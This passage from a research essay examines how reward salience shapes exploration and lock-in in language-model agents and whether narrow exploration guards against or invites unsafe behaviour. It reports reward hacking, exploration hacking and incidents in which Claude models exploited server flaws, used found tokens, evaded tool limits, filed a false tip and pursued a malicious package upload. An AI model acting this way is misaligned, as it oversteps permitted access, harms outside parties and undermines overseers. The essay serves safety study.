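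To test the effect of reward size separately, they forced the model's first choice, set its reward to a value between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then switched. Qwen3-32B and OLMo were much more likely to switch after a negative reward. When the reward was positive, its size had no consistent effect.

A wider comparison in the same study gives some support to the idea that large rewards suppress exploration. When the researchers divided all payoffs by 100, to 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, regret with misleading rank labels fell for both Qwen3-32B and OLMo in all three scenarios. In the bandit scenario, for example, Qwen3-32B's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.42.

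The labels can't fully explain this, because OLMo also explored more with the small payoffs when the labels were random strings. In the farming scenario, it tried an average of 1.4 options with the large payoffs and 2.7 with the small ones. Increasing the payoffs resembles multiplying a softmax agent's rewards, as described earlier, because the best option stayed the same and only the payoff sizes grew.

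However, each condition had only ten runs, and a language model may read the numbers in ways a simple algorithm can't. For example, it may treat a payoff of 0.25 as a low mark out of 1 but 25 as a reasonable amount. A cleaner test would keep the labels random and raise only the worst option's payoff, from 25 to 45, keeping the options in the same order.

### Greedy choices and frequent ones

OLMo's poor exploration with random labels is an example of greediness, or favouring the best option found so far over untried ones. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, measured greediness in Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models chose among coloured buttons 50 times. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them and the two larger ones tried 65%. Nearly all of this exploration was in the first ten choices. With 20 buttons, even the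 largest models tried only 45%.

Reasoning before each choice helped. Without it, all three models tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons.

Smaller models also had a frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the prompt, even if it earns little reward. Schmied and colleagues tested this with artificial histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model, which was mostly greedy.

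Greediness and frequency bias are both faults that keep the model pressing one button, so a researcher who records only repetition can't tell them apart. Greediness depends on reward, while frequency bias is closer to a habit.

The greedy models also did much better when the experimenters made them try every button once at the start. They could use information about rewards well enough when they had it, but they tended not to gather it on their own, which fits the view that lock-in comes from missing experience.

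Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller models with reinforcement learning on the rewards from their choices. The 2-billion-parameter model tried fewer buttons after 10,000 updates, but by 30,000 updates its coverage was 12% higher than before training. Its frequency bias also weakened. When a button had appeared ten times or fewer, the model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. Adding 1 point for each untried button raised coverage further, from about 50% to 70%.

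This result may not contradict the finding by Ye and colleagues that training on task success made agents explore less, because the two kinds of training rewarded different things. In a 50-step bandit, a model that finds a better button early can press it for the rest of the attempt, so exploring earns reward. A model that already knows how to finish a household task gains little by looking in every cupboard.

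### Working out the right choice and making another

A model can also identify the right action and then take a different one, which Schmied and colleagues call the knowing-doing gap. They asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate a score for each button and act on the result. It identified the right button 87% of the time, but it went on to press that button in only about 22% of all choices. In about 58% of all choices, it identified the right button and then pressed the best one it had already tried.

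The researchers' definitions make these two buttons differ only when the highest-scoring one is untried. The gap therefore seems to be mostly a tendency to avoid untried buttons, even after a calculation gives one the highest score.

Infants in the A-not-B task show a similar gap when they look at the toy's new hiding place but reach for the old one. In both cases, the infant or model repeats a recently rewarded action instead of taking the one it has apparently identified as correct.

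The two errors are similar, but only the model's is a failure of exploration, because the model lacks information about the reward from the untried button. The infant already knows where the toy is.

It is also less clear whether the model predicts that the untried button will be better, since it can apply a textbook rule when asked without making that prediction. There is no evidence that a model's preference fades during a delay, as a child's wrong response seems to. Giving the 2-billion-parameter model more room to reason during training did help, but that may be because it used the room to work on the problem rather than because a preference faded.

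### Repeating a call that has just failed

Agents often act through tool calls, which are short written commands that another program carries out, for example to look up a contact. If a call fails, the surrounding software usually adds the call and the error message to the prompt and asks the model to continue. Gumaan (2026) found in *Feedback That Backfires* that this record can make small models more likely to repeat the error.

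The study tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It compared the probability of a faulty call before and after the prompt included a record of its failure. Among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

The record shows the model both the text of the call and the fact that it failed. Gumaan separated these by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and found that the presence of the text accounted for 83% of the effect. With no reward to attract it, the model copied what it had just read, which resembles the frequency bias in the button task.

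The remedies support this explanation. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, while telling the model not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt altogether made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, since the model then received the same prompt that had led to the error. So a model may repeat a failed call either because the call is still in its prompt or because the prompt contains no record of it.

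Within each model family, the effect was weaker in larger models, but the study was limited to models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Extrapolating from its results suggests that the effect would vanish between 20 and 79 billion parameters, but Gumaan considers this range too uncertain to use as a prediction.

More capable models still repeat failed calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks when it planned one step at a time. When it planned further ahead, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%. The tasks were the same, so a difference in reward can't explain the drop.

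Some developers try to interrupt repetition as it happens. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes notices that prompt an agent to examine the last result before trying again. They appear when the agent has made the same call three times in a row or repeated the same cycle of actions several times.

### Loops in puzzles

An agent can also get stuck in a loop without making any mistake that would trigger an error message. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with eight disks takes at least 255 moves.

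The models made one move at a time and saw the result. They still returned to earlier positions and often continued the same way as before, about 40% of the time with eight disks. They also failed on easier versions of the puzzle than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. Lost context can't be the reason, because the prompt contained the full history of moves. But both models are now old, and the researchers ran each test only once.

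A robot experiment suggests that changing what the model sees can break such loops. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle in which some parts can move only after others have. Using a real robot arm, o1 solved it in 80% of trials whether it received camera images or an exact written description. It generally needed fewer steps with plain camera images, although it misread them more often.

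The researchers suspected that the misreadings were helping. In a simulation with GPT-4o, they deliberately misreported some outcomes. With accurate reports, the model solved 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, its success rate was about 2.85 times as high, and repeated sequences of actions were about 26% less common. Performance declined again when the share of false reports rose above 40%.

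The false information probably led the model to try something different, as a higher temperature might have done, since it can't have improved the model's understanding of the puzzle. Each noise level had only 30 trials, and Zenkri and Brock offer fewer loops as a plausible but unproven explanation. The goal was the same throughout, so the lock-in here depends on the information an agent receives about its actions.

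### Ten steps into a dead end

Newer models also stay with an unproductive approach, although usually less often. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked agents to answer questions by searching small collections of documents about fictional people and places. Before each agent began, the researchers put ten unproductive search steps in its record. A comparison group received ten neutral steps of the same length and form. The researchers then tested whether the agents would search in the productive direction.

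| Model | After neutral steps | After a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85% |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% |

Another model, MiniMax M2.5, showed no drop. The neutral steps rule out prompt length as the explanation, so something about the content of the failed work made the agents less likely to change direction.

People are more likely to continue with a plan once they have spent money or effort on it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. The agents' behaviour looks similar, but Xiao and Yu detected no difference in switching when they described the same work as someone else's. Attachment to their own investment therefore probably doesn't explain why the agents persist. A simpler explanation is that they continue the pattern set by ten steps in one direction.

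Written scenarios give a different result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found practically no sunk-cost effect when gpt-oss-120B read about a failing project and decided whether to continue, although the effect in people is about 35 percentage points. Those scenarios stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be cheaper. An agent has to work this out for itself during a search, so it may still persist there even if it answers the written scenarios correctly.

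A suggestion from the user can narrow a model's search more than a dead end does. When the user proposed a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points. The share of trials in which its searches found any opposing evidence fell by 41 points, so the model was looking in fewer places. Claude Opus 5 lost no accuracy. Other models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, found the opposing evidence as often as they did without the suggestion but still gave more wrong answers.

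The fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's searches directly measures reduced exploration in a strong model, but the cue that caused it was a hypothesis with no reward attached. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) found that early commitment is also the most frequent type of failure in ordinary reasoning across five model families. The model settles on a wrong approach early, and the rest of its reasoning adds little that helps predict the error.

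### One potion again and again

All these agents had a task to complete. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) instead let models choose their own goals in a potion-brewing game. Each of the six potions needed two or four ingredients in the right order. On each of 144 turns, the player chose a potion, tried a recipe and saw whether it worked. A surprise test at the end covered all the potions.

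The 175 people in the study gradually learned different recipes and then often practised them in rotation. They brewed their chosen potion correctly 40% of the time during the game and scored 64% in the final test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were more accurate than people during the game but less accurate in the test. The models tended to choose easy potions and repeat the ones they could already make. Runs of the same model also varied much less than people did.

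The result held when the researchers replaced potions and ingredients with invented words, so it doesn't depend on labels the way the bandit results did. The behavior is closer to greediness, because the models returned to whatever had produced a success message.

Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, which seems too strong. Nobody had told the players to learn every recipe or warned them about the test, so a model that kept making the same potion lost no reward and broke no instruction. It did learn less, which matters if people want to use such models to decide what to investigate.

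Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, explored widely and scored almost perfectly on the potions it had been able to practise. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and its drop in the test was somewhat smaller when it reasoned step by step.

### Switching too soon

Switching after every failure would be a mistake, as in the puzzles with the key and the hammer. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) finds that when switching helps a reasoning model depends partly on how good the model's first choice tends to be.

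Suppose one approach succeeds 60% of the time and another 20%. If a model picks one at random and fails, the probability that it picked the worse one is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. Its next attempt succeeds 47% of the time if it switches and 33% if it stays. But if the model picks the better approach 90% of the time, it probably used that approach even when it fails. Switching then succeeds 27% of the time, compared with 53% for staying.

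Tool calls often fail for temporary reasons, such as a server being briefly unavailable. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether open models would try again after such an error. Of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, five repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

This is the opposite of what Gumaan found, but these models were larger and the right response was different. The calls in Gumaan's study contained mistakes that would make them fail every time, while these calls would probably have worked on a second attempt. Counting repeated calls is therefore a poor measure of lock-in unless the researcher also knows whether repeating the call makes sense.

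The position of the error message changed what the models did next, even when its wording stayed the same. Woo and colleagues tried restating the error in a new user message, with a sentence of advice on whether to retry, correct the call or stop. This worked better when the failed exchange stayed in the prompt, because some Llama models gave up when it was removed. Removing a failed attempt had instead led Gumaan's smaller models to repeat it.

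This method raised success after visible errors on the ToolMaze benchmark by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, which also included silent errors.

Models that reason at length can also change approach too rarely or too often for reasons unrelated to the problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that models trained on other models' written reasoning chose strategies based on irrelevant wording. On arithmetic problems with altered rules, these models normally didn't go back to check their work. Making the answer begin with a word such as "Okay" led them to reconsider their steps and raised performance by up to 60%.

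## Is strong reward salience a safety hazard or a safeguard?

An agent that keeps repeating a failed tool call wastes time but usually does little harm. If it looks for another way, it may finish the task properly or it may find a way around a rule. So if a salient reward narrows exploration, it could make the agent more or less dangerous, depending on what the agent would otherwise have found.

### When narrow exploration is a hazard

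Suppose a model in training earns a point whenever a program passes its tests, and early on it finds that deleting a failing test also earns the point. Training then favours deletion, and the model may hardly ever try to fix the bug, even though a fix would earn as much. Çağatan and Zhao see this kind of hazard in their gridworld results, where models settled on a high-scoring strategy before they had found a safer one.

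A vivid proxy reward might also displace the intended goal without any further training. A customer service agent that sees a satisfaction score after every message could start trying to raise the score, for example by offering refunds that the company doesn't allow. The score's perceptual salience would cause this, even if the agent understood what the company wanted.

Close attention to a score can also lead an agent to focus on whatever produces it. OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Because this was an incident and not an experiment, it can't show whether a less prominent score would have prevented the break-in.

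When a model learns to cheat on a task, the harm may spread beyond that task. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. The paper attributes these behaviours to reward hacking. If that is right, locking in to a hack does more harm than the loss of task performance alone, but so does finding the hack through wider exploration.

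### When narrow exploration is a safeguard

RL can't reinforce a hack that the model never tries. Suppose a model uses a particular hack once in every 100,000 attempts on average. A training run of 10,000 attempts then has about a 10% chance of including the hack, while a run of a million attempts will include it about ten times. Anything that makes the model's attempts more varied may make the hack more likely to appear.

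Finding a hack once may not be enough for a model to learn it, either, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' models usually needed dozens of winning groups to learn a rare action. The algorithm treats a hack the same as a useful action if both earn the same reward. The extra attempts and exploration bonuses used to remedy lock-in therefore also help a model find rare hacks.

Another argument for narrowness is that a stuck agent is easy to notice. If it makes the same failed call twenty times, a simple counter can raise an alarm and a person can stop the agent. An agent that gets around the obstacle returns a finished result, which gives its supervisor less reason to check how it produced that result.

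Microsoft has proposed a rule that favours this kind of visible failure. Its 37-page draft code, released in September 2026, is meant to keep people in control of its AI (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code applies to Microsoft's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Under it, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

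A model could follow the rule and still explore widely, as long as it searched only among permitted methods and stopped when none of them worked. The rule supports the argument's claim that visible failure is valuable, but it gives no reason to make rewards more salient.

### What exploration changes

Wider exploration makes a model safer only if the reward favours the safe strategy, and narrow exploration does so only if the model finds the safe strategy first. The table shows this for a simple task in which one safe and one unsafe strategy both earn some reward. Under the table's assumptions, a narrow learner keeps the first strategy it finds, while a wide explorer tries both and keeps the one that earns more.

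| Found first | Earns more | Narrow learner ends with | Wide explorer ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Exploration changes the outcome only in the two middle rows, where it has opposite effects. Over many tasks, the narrow learner ends up unsafe as often as its first strategy is unsafe, while the wide explorer ends up unsafe as often as the unsafe strategy earns more reward.

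Suppose the first strategy a learner finds is unsafe in 10% of tasks, and the unsafe strategy earns more in 30%. Narrow learning, which keeps the first strategy, is then safer than wide exploration, which finds the one that earns more. If the designers fix their rewards so that the unsafe strategy earns more in only 2% of tasks, wide exploration becomes safer. The case for narrow learning is therefore strongest when designers don't trust their rewards, and it weakens as the rewards improve.

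The table simplifies real training, in which narrow learners sometimes find a second strategy by chance and wide explorers miss some. The two strategies may also earn the same reward, as laps and loops do in Boat Race, so exploring gives the model no reason to change. The table also counts every unsafe result equally, although a wide explorer may find a hack that does far more harm than the shortcut a narrow learner would have kept.

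### Agents that worked around the block

An agent can keep one goal while trying many ways to reach it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which some Claude models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on a server or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Others accessed data restricted by a token or a fee, or used link shorteners to get around a limit in their web tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

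Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들*, Park's (2026) Korean summary of the report. When a persistent model can't finish a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a public tool on a university's server during a scientific analysis. It then used a flaw in the server's software to run the calculation there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and requested the data directly.

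These are successes by the standards of a detour task, because the direct route was closed and the agent found a way around. But some of these barriers were there to keep people out, whereas the barrier in a detour task is only an obstacle.

Not every case fits this pattern. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip. The problem seems to have been a vague task more than a blocked one. Park notes that Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by specifying the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.

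More serious incidents occurred during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target computer. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which models gained access to real systems. According to the test prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. After failing to find money for a phone number, it found a free email provider that the repository hadn't blocked.

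A model that explored narrowly would probably have got stuck at the phone number. Mythos 5 was flexible about its methods but kept pursuing the goal. Anthropic calls this "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when doing so could lead to harm. Anthropic also found that the model disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet and repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

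To study this more systematically, Anthropic built a similar test whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. They took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

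The models differed in what made them stop. When researchers reran parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 continued even when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Requiring a model to fail rather than break the rules is of little use if the environment gives it no way to abort.

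The UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access when it gave Mythos 5 a similar challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

In all of the cybersecurity tests, the models were asked to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards, so the results overstate the risk in ordinary use. None of the tests compared a larger or more prominent reward with a smaller or less prominent one, so they can't show that reward salience caused the persistence. They still weaken the case for salience as a safeguard, because that case assumes that an agent strongly drawn to a goal will also pursue it narrowly.

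A system outside the agent can also stop a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This makes the failure visible, which is the benefit claimed for strong reward salience as a safeguard, without relying on the model to explore less.

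### From repeated failure to hacking

An agent that fails repeatedly at a task may become more likely to cheat, because training can strongly reinforce a rare success even when it is a hack. Suppose standard GRPO compares 16 attempts at a very hard problem, and the only one that earns the point does so through a hack. The hack gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so nearly all of the pressure to repeat a behavior favors the hack. If eight attempts succeed, including the same hack, each success gets +1, and the hack is reinforced no more than any of the seven honest solutions.

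Reward hacking is therefore a particular risk on hard problems, where a model most needs extra attempts to find an honest success and an early hack has the least competition from honest solutions. Pu and colleagues' results show that training on the hardest tasks can be worthwhile, but their approach is safe only if the checks on those tasks are difficult to exploit.

There is less evidence on whether failure makes a model cheat within a single task. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes tests of an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers identified a pattern in its internal activity that they labelled "desperation". This pattern grew stronger under pressure and made unethical choices, such as cheating, more likely. In one test, the model used a workaround to pass a coding task.

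Pressure can come from other sources, such as a threat to replace the model, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of repeated failure. The cases of persistence don't isolate it either. An obstacle often came before the workaround, but we can't tell how much difference the failure made without matched runs in which the approved tool worked. We also can't tell how many failures it takes before a model looks for a flaw in the server. It might try the approved tool ten times first, or it might look after one error.

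### A reward with a ceiling

One way to weaken a reward's pull is to cap the total an agent can collect from it, which might seem to make exploiting it hardly worthwhile. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with simple agents in a grid maze, where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps.

Besides the task reward, the agents had a satisfaction reward modelled on hunger. Each agent had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Every need started at 0.5 and grew slowly, up to a limit of 1. The agent's drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, and its satisfaction reward at each step was the amount by which the drive fell.

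These rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. For example, if the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.50 and then to 0.30, the rewards are 0.25 and 0.20, which total 0.45. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, and can't fall below zero, so no agent can collect more than 0.75 in an attempt.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start earned the full 0.75 at once, but solving the maze still earned more reward. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent that used the reset once or twice and then went to the goal would have earned at least 1.46, after a small discount for delay. The table gives results from the main condition, with 20 training runs in each row.

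| Reward and reset action | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task and satisfaction rewards, no reset | 20 |
| Both rewards, free reset | 1 |
| Both rewards, reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Both rewards, reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| Both rewards, reset costs 1 | 20 |

The satisfaction reward helped until the agent could trigger it directly. Across four versions of this maze task, agents with a free reset learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without one. In a second maze, agents learned the task in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. In the first maze, the agents that failed collected at least 93% of the available satisfaction, but less than half of the total reward they could have earned by solving the maze.

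The ceiling limited how much reward the exploit could give, but not how quickly or easily the agent could get it. The reset also removed the small rewards that led towards the goal. At the start, picking up the key relieves a need of 0.5 and gives a reward of about 0.25. Sixteen steps after a reset, in the version with slower growth, the need has only grown back to 0.1, so the reward is about 0.01. Losing these small rewards can't be the whole explanation, though, because agents trained without the satisfaction reward still learned the task in 11 of 20 runs.

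The agents chose almost at random among the seven available actions. In the main condition they pressed the reset button on only 6% of steps, less than half the rate expected from random choice, so they weren't locked in to it. The result is better described as a failure to learn than as a salient reward narrowing what the agents did.

Metoyer also tested lock-in more directly. With a fast-growing need and no reset, some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, even though this earned less than solving the maze. Metoyer hypothesized that agents fell into this loop because they discovered it before they found the goal, and predicted that starting them in the goal room early in training would cut the number of looping runs to four or fewer out of 20. But 10 of 20 runs ended in the loop with this change, compared with 9 without it.

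This counts against the idea that early success always cures lock-in. But an agent that starts beside the goal learns only the last part of the route and still has to learn what the key and the door are for.

Penalizing the reset worked much better than the ceiling. In a simplified maze, the best strategy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011 points. In training, a penalty of 0.01 made little difference, while 0.1 let every run learn the task. But designers can only set such a penalty if they know which action is the exploit. That was easy here because Metoyer had added the reset button, but nobody had listed the university server's flaw among the actions available to Claude Mythos Preview.

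### Steering motives as well as actions

Designers who can't remove every exploit might still influence what a model learns from using one. Riché and colleagues argue that RL explores motives as well as actions. They use "motives" to mean high-level features inside a model that affect its behaviour across many situations, not felt desires. A model that is being nice and one that is pretending to be nice can take the same actions during training and earn the same reward, so the reward can't be used to distinguish them.

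They see this as both a danger and an opportunity. If designers block an action that earns a high reward, training keeps pushing the model to find a way around the block, possibly through deception. If designers instead favour a better motive for the same action, the model loses no reward, so there is less pressure to evade the change.

Inoculation prompting works on this principle. Designers tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable in this exercise. A model that then exploits it is following instructions, so training may do less to strengthen a general tendency to cheat. Riché and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on reward hacking in coding environments, in which such prompts changed the model's behaviour in other settings even when its behaviour in training stayed the same.

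This makes a learned hack less dangerous, but it doesn't stop the model from learning it. A model that has learned to cheat when it has permission might also cheat again if a user later writes something that resembles the training prompt.

Filtering out the attempts that cheat may not be enough. Riché and colleagues also point to work in which training on correct outcomes still increased reward hacking, because the model's reasoning had contained thoughts about exploits. This suggests that RL can strengthen the reasoning behind an action as well as the action. But they acknowledge that no existing result cleanly separates the effect of shaping motives from that of shaping actions.

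A capable model that understood how RL worked might also steer its own training. It could choose to produce high-scoring attempts that expressed the motives it preferred, and training would then strengthen those motives. Researchers call this exploration hacking. It complicates the safeguard case, because a model could keep its exploration narrow to protect a bad motive as easily as a good one.

One idea from the discussion of Riché and colleagues' essay is to route any changes in the model's character into a separate component during training. Developers could watch how fast that component grew, trace its growth to particular environments, and discard the component afterwards. This would require finding the right internal features, which researchers can't yet do reliably.

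All of these proposals leave the reward as salient as before. They would be most useful when the reward's pull is so strong, or training so long, that the model will probably find the exploit anyway.

### Where the two cases part

#### Whether the first strategy is safe

Riché and colleagues think that models are fairly cooperative after learning to follow instructions, and that the greatest risks arise during the heavy RL that follows. If so, a model's first strategy in a new environment will often be safe, and narrow exploration would preserve it. But Park explains in a summary that a model rewarded for getting around restrictions in one environment can learn that this works and do it in others, so its first strategy in the next environment may already be a hack.

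Researchers could test the claims in the table above using puzzles with a known safe solution and a known unsafe one. Before RL, they would teach half of the models the safe solution and the other half the unsafe one. The safe solution would earn more reward in half of the puzzles and less in the rest. They would then train each group with little exploration and, in separate runs, with a lot, and count how often it ended with the unsafe solution. If the safeguard case is right, extra exploration should make that outcome more common when models start with the safe solution and the unsafe one earns more reward. If the hazard case is right, extra exploration should make it less common when models start with the unsafe solution and the safe one earns more.

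Developers would need to examine their own training environments to find out which situation is more common. They could check how often the original model's first successful attempt is safe, then search hard for the highest-scoring strategy and check how often that strategy is safe. The difference between the two rates would indicate whether more exploration was likely to help.

#### Whether the salient signal is the real goal

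Lock-in mainly hurts performance if the signal that draws the agent's attention is what the designers want, but if the signal is only a proxy, the agent may pursue it to the detriment of the goal. In Metoyer's maze, the agents could observe their needs directly, and they used a free reset to satisfy those needs instead of doing the task. The reset gave the agents something to attend to, but it also changed how they could earn reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a visible proxy.

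A cleaner test would give language model agents the same task, tools and final reward, and vary only the displayed score. One group would see the proxy after every step, another would see a measure of the intended goal, and a third would see neither. The test would also multiply the displayed numbers by 100 for half of the agents in the first two groups, which makes a score more striking without adding information. If a vivid proxy displaces the goal, agents that see it should earn less hidden reward than those that see no score, and the larger numbers should increase the loss. If any visible score narrows the search, agents that see either score should try fewer strategies than those that see none.

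#### Whether a blocked agent stops, repeats or works around

The evidence here suggests that a model's capability affects whether it gets stuck or finds a workaround. Gumaan's small models tended to repeat a failed call, while the much stronger Claude models often found another way. If this pattern holds, getting stuck will offer less protection as models improve. The newer Claude models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in the same test, which suggests that workarounds are not inevitable. But the two lines of work used very different tasks, and neither varied the reward.

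An experiment could block an agent's approved tool, leaving it able to report failure or use a forbidden route that works. Half of the tasks would also have a slower, permitted route. The researchers would offer 1, 10 or 100 points for success and record whether the agent reported failure, kept repeating the blocked action, took the permitted route or took the forbidden one. They could also test the effect of repeated failure by starting some agents with failed steps in their record and others with neutral steps, as Xiao and Yu did.

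The salience of a larger reward is a safeguard if it makes agents repeat the blocked action or report failure more often, and a hazard if it makes them take the forbidden route more often, especially when the slower permitted route is still open.
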